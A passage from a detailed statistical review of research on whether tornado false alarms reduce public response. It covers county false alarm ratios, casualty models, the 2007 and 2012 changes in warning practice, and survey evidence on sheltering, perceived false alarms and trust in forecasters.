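The official ratio may also be a poor guide to what residents experienced. Barnes, Brotzge and Erickson (2010), in *Tornado false alarms on days with no reported tornadoes*, found that 31.6% of false alarms between 2000 and 2004 came on days when the forecast office confirmed no tornado anywhere in its territory. The rest came on days with at least one confirmed tornado, and some residents may have considered those warnings close calls. If so, the official ratio overstates how many false alarms people thought they had experienced, by amounts that differ from place to place.

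Most importantly, casualty records don't show who sheltered. In 1987 a tornado killed 30 people in Saragosa, Texas, 22 minutes after forecasters issued a warning. Many residents watched Spanish-language television networks that never broadcast the warning, so some victims may not have known about it. Only surveys can show whether people heard a warning and what they did about it. In one survey, *Cry Wolf Effect?*, the county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether residents took protective action.

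Sutter and Simmons's results on lead time are also a reason for caution about their false alarm result. Warnings issued 6 to 10 minutes ahead cut deaths by 51% compared with no warning, but those issued 16 to 20 minutes ahead were associated with 57% more deaths. The two researchers suspect this is an anomaly, because a handful of exceptionally deadly tornadoes had long warnings. A few tornadoes could likewise make false alarms appear to increase deaths. The false alarm result is better supported, since it appears for both deaths and injuries and again in a later data set, but it comes from the same kind of model.

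### What happened when false alarms became less common

Comparing the same country before and after a change in warnings avoids some of these problems, since rural areas stay rural and most of the radars stay in the same places. The best opportunity for this comparison is October 2007, when the Weather Service replaced county warnings with storm-based ones. Cho and Kurdzo give these figures for the years before and after the change.

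| | Jan 1998–Sep 2007 | Oct 2007–Dec 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado warnings | 33,814 | 23,717 |
| Average area warned | 2,370 km² | 967 km² |
| False alarm ratio | 76.3% | 72.2% |

The ratio fell by only 4.1 points, and not all of that is due to the switch, because forecasters changed their practices again in 2012. Cho and Kurdzo's coefficient predicts that a fall of this size would reduce casualties by about 2%, or fewer than 30 people a year. That effect is too small to detect in national totals, which averaged 1,187 casualties a year over the two decades and included more than 3,000 from the outbreak of April 2011 alone.

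The number of false alarms each person experienced changed far more than the ratio did. The total area warned each year (warnings per year multiplied by their average area) fell by about 73%, so on average a given house was under a false alarm only about a quarter as often as before. This matches the estimate by Sutter and Erickson (2010), in *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, that the switch would save over 160 million of the 234 million person-hours spent under warnings each year.

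Cho and Kurdzo estimate that a warning reduced casualties by about 55% over the full two decades but only by about 43% in the storm-based period (exp(−0.556) ≈ 0.57). If people tire of warnings because of the number of false alarms, they should have responded much better after 2007, and warnings should have prevented a larger share of casualties. The estimates are only weak evidence against a strong effect of the number of false alarms, because powerful tornadoes tend to come in outbreaks and to have good warnings, so the 2011 outbreak could have made warnings look less protective than they were.

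The other major change was that detection and the false alarm ratio both fell after 2011. In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Brooks and Correia date this change to 2012, when lead time also fell, and found little change at the 2007 switch. In 2011, forecasters warned of 70% of tornadoes before touchdown, but from 2013 to 2016 they warned of only about 50%. Average lead time for tornadoes warned of before touchdown dropped from 18.8 minutes over 1986–2011 to 15.6 minutes over 2012–2016. Many warnings that would once have lasted 45 minutes now lasted 30. In *NWS Tornado Warnings*, a regional analysis, Kennedy, Brooks and Correia (2019) also found that detection and the false alarm ratio fell significantly from 2012.

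*Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Death*, a later study by Chatwin, Brooks and Klockow McClain of tornadoes up to 2023, allows a rough check of whether this made warnings more effective. The study found no significant relationship between lead time and deaths, but it also gives the share of tornadoes that killed someone. That share fell from about 3.1% in the years just before 2012 to 2.0% afterwards for tornadoes with a warning, and from about 1.2% to 0.8% for those without one.

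Both shares dropped by about a third. If fewer false alarms had made people take warnings more seriously, the drop should have been larger for tornadoes with a warning, but it was only slightly larger. The comparison is crude because the earlier period includes 2011 and the change in practice altered which tornadoes got warnings. Chatwin and colleagues found that 47% of tornadoes struck without warning after 2012, up from 34%. If the additional unwarned tornadoes were mostly weak, they would have lowered the death rate for tornadoes without a warning.

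### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Brooks and Correia explain the 2012 changes with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well forecasters can tell dangerous storms from harmless ones and how much evidence they want before they warn. The theory treats all the evidence about a storm as a single score. Storms that produce tornadoes tend to score higher than storms that don't, but the two groups overlap. Forecasters warn when the score passes some threshold. Moving the threshold reduces either false alarms or misses but increases the other, while better radar or better science moves the two groups apart and can reduce both.

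D′ is the distance between the groups' averages, in standard deviations. Brooks and Correia put it between 1 and 1.35 for 2008–2011 and assume that one in ten storms that forecasters consider warning for produces a tornado. The following example uses a D′ of 1.2 and 1,000 storms, with two thresholds half a standard deviation apart.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes with a warning | 69 | 50 |
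| Tornadoes missed | 31 | 50 |
| False alarms | 218 | 104 |
| Probability of detection (POD) | 69% | 50% |
| False alarm ratio (FAR) | 76% | 68% |

The higher threshold cuts false alarms by more than half, but the false alarm ratio falls by only eight points because there are also fewer correct warnings. POD falls by 19 points. This is consistent with Brooks and Correia's calculation that, around the current false alarm ratio, detection changes about twice as much as the ratio. They conclude that forecasters' skill stayed about the same in 2012 and that only the threshold changed.

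Cho and Kurdzo's coefficients give a rough idea of what such a change does to casualties. The lower ratio would reduce them by about 5%. But a warning cuts a tornado's casualties by 55%, so reducing the share with a warning from 69% to 50% would raise them by about 17%:

(1 − 0.55 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.55 × 0.69) ≈ 1.17

The combined effect is about 11% more casualties. On these numbers, raising the threshold does more harm than good, even if the whole effect of the false alarm ratio is a cry-wolf effect. Cho and Kurdzo also warn against sacrificing detection to reduce false alarms.

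The harm from lost warnings after 2012 was probably smaller than calculated. The calculation assumes that warnings declined equally for strong and weak tornadoes, but Brooks and Correia found that most of the decline was among EF0 and EF1 tornadoes, which hurt relatively few people. The benefit could also be larger than 5%. If a ten-point rise in the ratio increases deaths by 10% to 25%, as the 2009 results roughly imply, the eight-point fall would prevent between 7% and 17% of deaths.

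Simmons and Sutter found in 2009 that false alarms and lead times had about equal effects on casualties. They inferred that with a false alarm effect that large, the Weather Service couldn't save lives by accepting more false alarms for better detection, or by accepting worse detection for fewer false alarms.

Saving more lives would then require forecasters to get better at telling which storms will produce tornadoes. In the 2010 chapter, Sutter and Simmons estimate that ideal lead times for the 46% of tornadoes that had five minutes' warning or less would cut deaths by a further 21% and injuries by 15%. With the technology of the time, this would have meant more false alarms. Better technology can improve both detection and the false alarm ratio. After Doppler radar was installed, the share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 35% to 60%, while the false alarm ratio fell from 79% to 76%.

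## Surveys of what warned residents did

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* linked more false alarms to more deaths and injuries, but casualty records can't show whether the victims had ignored a warning. Two research teams have asked residents what they did when warned and compared the answers with their county's false alarm ratio (FAR). One team found that people in counties with a higher FAR were much less likely to shelter, while the other found no relationship.

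### Telephone interviews after 17 events

Trainor and colleagues tried to reach people while they still remembered the storm clearly. From 2008 to 2010, mostly in spring and summer, a team member searched the news and Weather Service bulletins for a recent tornado or tornado warning. Interviewers then spent about two weeks telephoning households in an affected county before moving on to the next event. They completed 804 interviews after 17 events in 11 states, with 17 to 91 per event.

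Working this fast lowered the response rate to 11%, because interviewers called each number at most four times instead of the more usual ten to twelve. They also called only landlines. Women made up 66% of the sample and people over 65 made up 31%, compared with county averages of 51% and 13%.

The team looked for events that had probably produced a tornado, so most of the people they interviewed had faced a threat that was more real than usual. Tornadoes struck in 14 of the 17 events, including an EF4 in three of them. Two other events, in Tulsa and Denver, were false alarms. At Rush Springs, Oklahoma, assessments of what happened conflicted. In the Bronx, forecasters missed the tornado, so the 17 interviews there provide little evidence of how people respond to warnings.

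Interviewers asked people whether they had taken protective action and what they had done. The researchers sorted the answers to the second question into three groups: doing nothing, seeking information or protecting property, and sheltering. They averaged each county's official false alarm ratio over three years, including the year of the event.

They then used logistic regression, which models the odds of an action. If *p* is the probability that someone acts, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the model is

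ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × FAR + other factors

Here *b* is the change in the log odds for each percentage point of FAR. The other factors included age, sex, race, children at home, a family emergency plan, past tornado experience, trust in local forecasters and the number of recent tornadoes in the county.

The coefficient *b* was −0.020 for taking any action (p = 0.003). Compared with doing nothing, it was −0.027 for seeking information or protecting property (p = 0.017) and −0.049 for sheltering (p < 0.001). People with children or an emergency plan were also more likely to act. Residents' own estimates of how often warnings were false did not predict what they did.

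Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between false alarms and protective behaviour, but they urged "significant caution" in interpreting it. One reason for caution is that the fit statistics imply much smaller samples than 804. The main model has a chi-square of 56.156 and a Cox and Snell R² of 0.142, which together give the number of cases:

n = −56.156 / ln(1 − 0.142) ≈ 367

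The same calculation gives about 319 cases for the model of particular actions. The correlations between the three types of answer imply that about 37% of people sheltered, 47% sought information or protected property, and 16% did nothing. If those shares also hold for the 319, only about 50 people did nothing, or three per event, and the sheltering result comes from comparing everyone else with them.

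The two models also seem to classify people differently. The fit statistics of the any-action model imply a split of roughly 60 to 40 between those who acted and those who didn't, but they don't show which group was larger. At least roughly 40% therefore counted as taking no action, far more than 16%. Perhaps many people who had only checked the television or looked outside told interviewers that they had taken no protective action.

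### Online surveys in the Southeast

The southeastern states have more tornado deaths than any other part of the country, partly because so many people there live in mobile homes. For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto ran four online surveys in 12 of these states, from Arkansas to Virginia, in July and August 2016. Two were for mobile-home residents and two for people in other housing. A commercial survey company recruited the participants to fill demographic quotas. The researchers reported a total of 4,162 participants, of whom 4,049 remained after they removed responses of doubtful quality.

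Participants reported whether they had received a tornado watch or warning. They then reported whether they had taken action afterwards, answering yes, no or that they couldn't recall. The question defined action as a physical response, "like going to a safe place in your home or collecting supplies".

The researchers used participants' zip codes to find each person's county, then calculated the county's false alarm ratio from Iowa State University's database of storm-based warnings for July 2011 to July 2016. The average participant lived in a county with about 12.6 tornado warnings over those five years and a false alarm ratio of 87% or 88%, depending on the survey.

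That average is much higher than the national ratio of about 72% for 2007 to 2017. The Southeast gets many brief, weak tornadoes, which may be harder to predict and confirm. The counting method may also have raised the figure, if a warning polygon covering several counties counted as a false alarm in each county the tornado missed.

Lim and colleagues ran one regression for the first two surveys and another for the last two, controlling for age, sex, race, income, children, housing and state. Judging by the fit statistics, the regressions included about 1,331 and 1,191 cases. Even after losing over a third of the participants, these samples were several times larger than Trainor's.

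County FAR did not significantly predict action in either regression. The odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of acting change, was 1.762 in the first two surveys (p = 0.192) and 1.337 in the last two (p = 0.546). These ratios look large because they compare a county with no false warnings to one where every warning was false.

The number of warnings had no clear effect on whether residents acted. Ten more warnings over the five years were associated with about 15% higher odds of acting in one regression and 11% in the other, but neither result was statistically significant. At these counties' false alarm rates, nearly nine of those ten warnings would have been false, so the odds should have fallen if people simply tired of false alarms as they accumulated.

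### A common scale

Trainor's coefficients apply to one percentage point of FAR, while the southeastern odds ratios apply to the whole range from 0% to 100%. Both are easier to compare for a rise of ten percentage points:

Trainor, any action: exp(−0.020 × 10) ≈ 0.82

Trainor, sheltering: exp(−0.049 × 10) ≈ 0.61

Southeast, first two surveys: 1.762^0.1 ≈ 1.06

Southeast, last two surveys: 1.337^0.1 ≈ 1.03

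Neither paper gives confidence intervals for these figures, but they can be roughly calculated from the p-values. A p-value of 0.003 corresponds to an estimate about 2.97 standard errors from zero, so the standard error of Trainor's any-action coefficient is about 0.020 / 2.97 = 0.0067. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. The p-value for sheltering is too small to use this way, so the interval below is calculated from the published standard error of 0.012.

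| Study and action | Odds ratio for ten points more FAR | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues: any action | 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.93 |
| Trainor and colleagues: information or property | 0.76 | 0.61 to 0.95 |
| Trainor and colleagues: sheltering | 0.61 | 0.48 to 0.78 |
| *Cry Wolf Effect?*: first two surveys | 1.06 | 0.97 to 1.15 |
| *Cry Wolf Effect?*: last two surveys | 1.03 | 0.94 to 1.13 |

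If 60% of people in a county act on a warning, an odds ratio of 0.82 means that about 55% would act in an otherwise identical county with a false-alarm ratio ten points higher. With the southeastern estimates, about 61% would act. Trainor's two coefficients for particular actions imply a slightly larger drop in sheltering. A ten-point rise would reduce the share who sheltered in that sample from 37% to about 31% and increase the share who did nothing from 16% to 21%.

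The two studies disagree by more than chance can easily explain if every interview is treated as independent evidence, which is a bad assumption for Trainor's survey. Under that assumption, the southeastern estimates combine to an odds ratio of about 1.05, with an interval of 0.98 to 1.11. If the true effect were the same in both studies, a gap as wide as the one between 1.05 and Trainor's 0.82 would occur only about once in a thousand times. The gap for sheltering is even wider.

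### Only 17 events

Everyone Trainor's team interviewed about a given event lived in the same county, so they all had the same county FAR. They had also been through the same storm at the same time of day, with the same television coverage. If most people in a county sheltered because the tornado was huge and struck while they were at home, 50 interviews there would mostly provide the same information.

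Responses can vary widely from one storm to the next. *Measuring Tornado Warning Reception, Comprehension, and Response in the United States* (Ripberger, Krocak and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of three tornado warnings in Oklahoma City, in which 58%, 79% and 43% of participants took protective action. The local forecast office was the same each time, so differences in its skill are unlikely to explain the 36-point spread.

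Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if people in the same group are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all give the same answer. For a factor such as county FAR, which is the same for everyone in a group, similarity inflates the variance of an estimate by roughly

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the average number of people per group. Trainor's main model had about 22 people per event. The three Oklahoma City figures imply a ρ of roughly 0.14, which would multiply the variance by nearly four and the standard error by nearly two.

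The researchers ran their regressions in the statistics package SPSS and do not mention adjusting for these groups. The next table shows roughly how adjusting would change the intervals for a ten-point rise. The adjusted intervals also extend 2.13 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, because 17 groups are too few to estimate precisely how much groups differ.

| Intraclass correlation (ρ) | Any action (odds ratio 0.82) | Sheltering (odds ratio 0.61) |
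|---|---|---|
| 0, no adjustment | 0.72 to 0.93 | 0.48 to 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 to 1.00 | 0.43 to 0.87 |
| 0.10 | 0.64 to 1.05 | 0.40 to 0.94 |
| 0.14 | 0.62 to 1.09 | 0.38 to 0.99 |

If responses to the same event are even slightly similar, the any-action result is compatible with no effect. The sheltering result is more robust, but when this similarity (ρ) is 0.14, it only just excludes an odds ratio of 1. The real ρ could be higher or lower, because the estimate comes from only three warnings in one city, and controls for things like emergency plans may already account for some of the similarity.

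At a ρ of 0.14, chance would produce a gap as wide as the one between Trainor's any-action result and the southeastern estimates about 7% of the time. For the gap in sheltering, the figure is about 2%. The southeastern study doesn't mention such an adjustment either, and 1,321 of its participants lived in Florida, an average of about 20 in each of the state's 67 counties. But they weren't all describing the same storm, so the adjustment should be smaller. Chance could therefore explain much of the disagreement over whether people act at all, but it explains the difference in sheltering less convincingly.

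### The event affects its own false alarm ratio

Trainor's measure of FAR also has a timing problem, because it includes the year of the event and therefore the event itself. Suppose two counties have each had three warnings, all false, and then receive a fourth. If a tornado strikes only the first county, its FAR falls to 75%, while the second county's stays at 100%.

People in the first county are more likely to have seen a funnel cloud, lost power or watched live coverage of the damage, which makes them more likely to have sheltered. A regression would link the lower false-alarm ratio to more sheltering, even though both counties had the same false-alarm record when the sirens sounded.

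The distortion is worst where the ratio depends on only a few warnings. The researchers' verification data began in October 2007, so for the four counties in the 2008 interviews, the intended three-year average can have covered at most 15 months. Many counties would have had only a few warnings in that time. If the average also covered the rest of the calendar year, it included some warnings issued after the interviews.

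Only 72 of the 804 interviews followed a clear false alarm, so this flaw probably doesn't explain the whole result. But the line is fitted to only 17 points, including Tulsa and Denver, and one or two unusual counties could tilt it noticeably. None of the models controls for whether a tornado occurred, how strong it was or when it struck. Repeating the analysis without the two false alarms, and with ratios from earlier warnings only, would show how much these problems matter.

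Trainor's sample also came from whole counties, while a warning polygon might cover only part of one. Some people who did nothing may have been right, since they were outside the warned area. Sherman-Morris, Vaughn and Senkbeil (2022) cite an earlier study by Nagele and Trainor, which found no relationship between being inside the polygon and taking action. That suggests location didn't distort the results much, perhaps because few people knew where the polygon's edges were.

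### Differences between regions

Regional differences can also look like a cry-wolf effect in a national survey. DeWinter-Maciag and McPherson (2023), in *A Spatial Analysis of Decisions Made in Response to Simulated Tornado Warnings*, review research showing that false alarm ratios in 2000–2004 were significantly higher in the Southeast and in the Midwest and East than on the Plains. They also cite survey evidence that people respond most to tornado warnings in the central states, where tornadoes are a familiar danger. Regardless of how accurate the warnings are, someone who grew up in Oklahoma may shelter more readily than someone in South Carolina because of school drills and local television.

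Of Trainor's 804 interviews, 360 came from Oklahoma and Kansas, so differences between the Plains and everywhere else could heavily influence the results. The models controlled for personal experience of tornadoes and for the number of recent tornadoes in the county, which should capture some of these differences. The regional explanation also doesn't fit the data neatly, because counties with more recent tornadoes had slightly higher false alarm ratios and their residents sheltered slightly less. One would expect the opposite if the Plains counties accounted for the result.

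The southeastern study controlled for state, so it mainly compared people with others in the same state. That removes most regional differences in culture and preparedness. The same control wouldn't work for Trainor's survey, because nine of its 11 states contributed only one county each. It would leave only comparisons among six events in Oklahoma and between two in Mississippi.

Controlling for state could also remove part of a real cry-wolf effect. If a state's television stations cover false alarms heavily, everyone there might become more sceptical, whatever their own county's record, and comparing counties within the state would miss this. The control still makes the southeastern result more credible, because an effect that disappears when people are compared with others in their own state is as likely to come from something else about the state as from false alarms.

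### Counties where every warning was false

About 30% of the southeastern participants lived in a county with a false alarm ratio of 100%, and the average was 87% or 88%. The ratios therefore varied less than they would in a national sample, and the study provides very little evidence about what would happen if a county's ratio fell to 50%.

Some of the variation in the southeastern ratios is due to luck. If every warning has an 88% chance of being false, a county with 13 warnings has about a 19% chance that all of them will be false, and a county with five has about a 53% chance. If every county had the average number of warnings, luck would account for roughly 40% of the variation. The true share is probably higher, since many counties had fewer warnings.

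Even if a run of false alarms happened by chance, residents still experienced it. But if they judge warnings by more than five years of history, or by an area wider than their county, the official false alarm ratio is a noisy measure of their experience, which pulls the estimated odds ratios towards 1.

If half of the variation were noise, correcting for it would roughly double the logarithms of the odds ratios. The lower ends of the two southeastern intervals would fall from 0.97 and 0.94 to about 0.94 and 0.88, still above Trainor's 0.82. These surveys could therefore miss a small cry-wolf effect because of noise, but noise would have to make up more than half of the variation for them to miss one as large as Trainor's.

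Trainor's false alarm ratios are probably even more affected by chance, because they cover shorter periods. If that noise were unrelated to people's behaviour, the true effect would be even stronger than the odds ratios of 0.82 and 0.61 indicate. That seems doubtful, because most of the population believed false alarms were rare. More likely, some of the apparent effect comes from the storms themselves.

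### Memory and the meaning of action

The southeastern surveys are weakest on what people did. Lim and colleagues did not limit how far back participants could recall, so someone could have described a warning from the previous month or several years earlier. An Alabama resident might well remember 27 April 2011, when tornadoes killed 252 people in the state. The false alarm records start in July 2011, so in that case they would cover only the period after the behaviour they are meant to explain.

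People may also remember their past behaviour as better than it was, and vague memories tend to obscure differences between counties. Trainor's interviews have a clear advantage here because they took place within about a month of a specific event.

The surveys also define action differently. In Trainor's survey, looking for information could count as action. The southeastern question was about physical responses, but these included collecting supplies as well as sheltering, and could be responses to a watch or a warning. Gathering torches and water during a watch is sensible preparation, but it is much easier than taking shelter.

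This difference could matter if false alarms make people less willing to shelter without making them ignore warnings. Trainor's coefficients fit that pattern. Among people who did something, a ten-point rise in FAR multiplied the odds of sheltering, rather than seeking information or protecting property, by about 0.80 (exp(−0.49 + 0.27)). A southeastern resident who once sheltered but now only collects supplies would still answer yes to the survey question.

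Across the four surveys, 1,341 participants who hadn't acted said this was because they hadn't believed the storm was a threat, 868 because a previous experience had indicated they weren't in danger, and 459 because they hadn't believed the alert was accurate. The published percentages (33%, 21% and 11%) seem to be shares of the whole sample, so the shares among people who did nothing would be higher.

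A "previous experience" might be a false alarm or a real tornado that passed safely to the north. Some of these 868 people may well have shown a cry-wolf effect. The regressions suggest only that such people were no more common in counties with higher ratios. This could happen if people remember one or two warnings vividly and pay little attention to the overall record.

The surveys also covered different periods. Trainor's interviews ended before the Weather Service changed its practices in 2012 and before phone alerts became common. Bentley (2021) notes that by March 2016 every tornado warning carried a tag showing whether someone had observed the tornado or only radar had indicated it. Residents who notice the tag can discount radar-only warnings and still shelter from a confirmed tornado, so past false alarms might do less harm. But many of the warnings the southeastern participants remembered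 would have come before the tags were in use everywhere, so the tags probably explain little of the difference.

The southeastern surveys are better evidence on whether a high county FAR has a large effect, because they cover many more counties and don't compare places as different as Oklahoma and the Bronx. They make it unlikely that a ten-point rise in FAR reduces physical action, as the survey defined it, by nearly as much as Trainor's coefficients suggest. They can't rule out a reduction of a few per cent in the odds of acting, or a shift from sheltering to milder precautions. *Cry Wolf Effect?* concludes that a forecaster who is undecided about a tornado warning should issue it. The results support that advice as long as the warning has a reasonable chance of being correct, but they don't show that additional false alarms do no harm.

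### Later surveys

As of October 2026, no survey appears to have repeated the comparison between a county's actual false alarm ratio and what its residents did. The University of Oklahoma began a related yearly national survey in 2017, and Ripberger and colleagues used its 2018 edition, with 3,000 adults, to develop consistent measures of whether people receive, understand and respond to tornado warnings. Earlier surveys had defined protective action in so many ways that their results were hard to compare. The new measures cover warnings in general, so they show how responsive people say they are rather than what they did in a particular storm.

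DeWinter-Maciag and McPherson analysed decisions by 4,331 people in a simulation. In each of 96 rounds, participants saw a warning map and chose whether to shelter aircraft for $3,000 or risk losing $6,000. People in the southern states tended to make more expensive choices. A computer program determined when a tornado struck, so the results show how people respond to stated odds but not how false alarms where they live affect whether they take shelter.

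Ellis, Corey and colleagues (2026), in *Tornadoes Without Warning*, studied protective action during an EF2 tornado in Knox County, Tennessee, in August 2023. The Weather Service had issued a tornado watch and several severe thunderstorm warnings, but no tornado warning. The study helps show what people do when forecasters miss a tornado, which is the risk of issuing fewer warnings, but it doesn't measure the effect of earlier false alarms.

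Researchers could test this better by interviewing people soon after each event, as Trainor did, but covering many more events. At a ρ of 0.14, the 367 people in Trainor's main model provide about as much information on county FAR as 95 independent people would. Doubling the interviews at the same 17 events would raise that number to only about 106, while interviewing the same number of people per event at 34 events would raise it to about 190.

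## Surveys and interviews on perceived false alarms and trust

In the usual account of the cry-wolf effect, residents notice that warnings have been false, trust the next one less and so respond to it less. County records show how many warnings were false, and reports of sheltering show how people responded, but neither measures perception or trust. Several research teams have asked residents about both, starting with whether they notice false alarms at all. If they don't, the usual account must be wrong, even if people in counties with more false alarms do shelter less.

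### What residents call a false alarm

In their telephone survey, Trainor and colleagues asked people to describe a false alarm in their own words. Three coders sorted the answers into six groups.

| What the answer described | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| A reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen | 41.1% |
| A warning without good cause | 35.2% |
| Don't know, or no clear answer | 8.5% |
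| A siren test or a fault in the warning system | 6.8% |
| Nothing happened, with no further explanation | 6.1% |
| There is no such thing | 2.3% |

The largest group, whose definition was closest to the official one, thought of a funnel cloud that never touched down or a storm that weakened before it reached them. The second group thought someone was at fault. Some blamed a spotter who had mistaken a cloud for a tornado, and a few believed that forecasters had lied. The official false alarm ratio (FAR) does not measure blame, but most people who understood the term mentioned blame without being asked.

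Some people also count false alarms that the Weather Service doesn't. Most places under a tornado watch don't get a tornado, but *Cry Wolf Effect?* cites interviews in three southern states in which residents called a watch or a siren a false alarm if no tornado clearly followed.

In Trainor's raw correlations, people who reserve the term "false alarm" for groundless warnings reported slightly more false alarms (0.152), even though their definition excludes reasonable warnings. The regression seems to show the reverse, which Trainor and colleagues call counterintuitive. The layout of the regression table may explain the difference. Its rows for children, emergency plans and past experience all show the effect of *not* having them. If the rows for definitions work the same way, the sign is reversed and the two results agree. People who think false alarms are groundless would then also think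 they are common, which looks more like general distrust than a careful count.

In *False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007), Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues proposed judging warnings on a continuum instead of by the official categories of right and wrong. This separates mistakes from warnings that were reasonable given the uncertainty but turned out wrong. A warning for a storm that nearly produced a tornado is a close call, and residents may not hold it against the forecaster.

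The difference can be large. Suppose a county had 20 warnings, of which 5 were followed by a tornado, 6 were close calls and 9 came to nothing:

Official ratio: (6 + 9) / 20 = 75%

Close calls counted as successes: 9 / 20 = 45%

Close calls left out: 9 / 14 ≈ 64%

Two counties with the same official ratio could therefore give their residents very different experiences. But the model doesn't specify how near a tornado has to come for residents to see the warning as correct. In *Staying Safe in a Tornado*, Walters, Mason and colleagues cite a study in which people did not take cover if the tornado was more than five miles away. For someone ten miles from the damage, even a warning officially counted as a hit may seem like a false alarm. Most false alarms come on days with a tornado somewhere in the forecast office's territory, but these territories cover many counties, so for most residents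 few of those warnings would have involved a nearby tornado.

### How common residents think false alarms are

Trainor and colleagues asked people how frequent local false alarms were, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (very frequent), and 64.8% answered 1 or 2. The southeastern surveys used a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer in the first two was 39, which *Cry Wolf Effect?* reports as a perceived false alarm ratio of 39%. The actual ratio in these respondents' counties averaged 87%.

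Both surveys asked how frequent false alarms were, not what share of warnings were false, so the answers don't show that residents greatly underestimate the ratio. The average southeastern participant's county had only about two false alarms a year, and since storm-based warnings often cover only part of a county, many homes would have been inside fewer. Someone who calls two false alarms a year infrequent isn't mistaken. A county whose only warning in five years was false has a ratio of 100%, but its residents would be right to say that false alarms are rare.

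A fairer test is whether people report more false alarms in counties with higher official ratios. In the southeastern surveys they did not. The correlation between perceived and actual ratios was 0.013 among 1,953 people and 0.009 among 1,884, with a margin of error of about 0.045 either way. Even a correlation of 0.06, roughly the top of that range, would mean that the county's ratio explained less than half a per cent of the variation in people's answers. Trainor's raw correlation of 0.075 was statistically significant but explained only slightly more, and the county's ratio did not predict perceptions once the model controlled for other factors.

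The wording of the question may partly explain this. If people were reporting the number of false alarms, their answers should correlate with the number in their county rather than the false alarm ratio, but neither paper reports that comparison.

Many participants may also have been guessing. Lim and colleagues asked separately how accurate tornado alerts were. The average answer was about 64, which is consistent with the average of 39 for false alarms because the two add up to roughly 100. But individuals' two answers should also have a strong negative correlation, since anyone who thinks that 80% of alerts are false should rate their accuracy at about 20%. The correlations were instead slightly positive, at 0.079 in the first two surveys and 0.033 in the last two. Lim and colleagues suggest that people treat false alarms and accuracy as separate topics. It seems at least as likely that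 many had no firm opinion on either.

Guessing can hide a real relationship, but only extreme guessing could hide a strong one here. Even if only a quarter of the variation in people's answers reflected what they believed, the true correlation with the county's false-alarm ratio would be about twice the measured one, or at most about 0.12.

Most people in Trainor's survey were judging the warnings within weeks of a correct one, which may also explain their low ratings. The researchers had found similarly low ratings in another survey, but it also followed a recent event.

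These results make it harder to explain why Trainor found less sheltering in counties with higher ratios. If false alarms discourage sheltering only because people perceive them, the correlation between a county's ratio and sheltering should be roughly the product of the correlations along the way:

county ratio → perceived false alarms: 0.075

perceived false alarms → sheltering: −0.026

product: 0.075 × −0.026 ≈ −0.002

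Trainor found a correlation of −0.196 between counties' false alarm ratios and sheltering, which is about a hundred times larger. Trust doesn't explain this correlation either. Residents of counties with higher ratios trusted local forecasters slightly less (−0.122), but trust had almost no correlation with sheltering (0.021). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect through trust of only about −0.003.

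Trainor and colleagues suggest that false alarms may influence even people who misjudge how frequent they are. This is possible, since someone could get into the habit of waiting a few minutes after a siren without ever counting how often it had been wrong. But with only 17 events, it is at least as plausible that the counties or storms differed in some way unrelated to false alarms.

### From errors to trust

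A larger survey did find the steps that the usual account requires. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) probably used data from the survey described in a conference paper with the same title (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2013). In September 2012, 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions took that survey online. The sample was balanced to resemble the census.

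The researchers matched people's answers to the Weather Service's archives of warnings and tornadoes. How accurate people thought the warnings were depended partly on how accurate they had been, and partly on people's knowledge and demographic characteristics. People who thought the warnings less accurate trusted the Weather Service less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to choose protective action in response to a hypothetical warning.

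Both missed tornadoes and false alarms reduced trust, according to the summary in *Cry Wolf Effect?*. An office that raised its warning threshold could therefore lose as much trust through misses as it gained by cutting false alarms. LeClerc's road-salting experiment raised a similar difficulty.

Showing that each step exists doesn't show that the whole effect is large. Suppose that actual errors, perceived errors, trust and response are each linked to the next by a correlation of 0.3, which would be respectable for a survey. If there were no other path between them, the correlation between actual errors and response would be

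0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

If the first correlation were only 0.075, as in Trainor's survey, the product would fall to about 0.007. The values for the later steps are invented, but they show how Ripberger and colleagues could be right about every step even if false alarms had very little effect on what people did.

This also helps to explain why they found a link between actual and perceived errors when the other two surveys did not. In a simple comparison of 4,006 people, a correlation of just over 0.03 is statistically significant, so Trainor's raw correlation of 0.075 would easily be significant in a sample that size. But his regression on perceptions, judging by its fit statistics, included only about 420 people, so a weak relationship could easily disappear once he added the other factors. The link may be about the same size in both studies.

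The southeastern surveys had many respondents, but most lived in counties with very high false alarm ratios, so the ratios varied less. A survey of tornado-prone regions in general probably includes more counties with lower ratios, which makes any link to the ratio easier to find. Ripberger and colleagues also studied perceptions of accuracy, which can reflect missed tornadoes as well as false alarms. Residents are more likely to notice a tornado that strikes without warning than a false alarm, which they may sleep through.

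Their last step is the most likely to be weaker in practice, because it relies on a hypothetical warning. People who have just said they trust the Weather Service will probably also say they would follow its advice. Trainor asked about real storms and found that each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with about 30% higher odds of taking some action, though the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066). Trainor found no sign that trust made people more likely to shelter.

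The evidence is mixed even for intentions. *Cry Wolf Effect?* reports that Lindell and colleagues (2016) found only a very weak and statistically insignificant negative correlation between people's earlier experience of false alarms and how likely they thought they were to shelter immediately.

Trust could also affect how many errors people perceive. Someone who likes the local forecaster may forgive a false alarm that someone who dislikes him would remember. Trainor and colleagues analysed the relationship in that direction and found that each extra point of trust was associated with about 26% lower odds of giving a higher rating for the frequency of false alarms. They acknowledge that trust and perceived false alarms probably affect each other. A survey that measures both at the same time can't separate the two effects.

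### Do people who expect false alarms shelter less?

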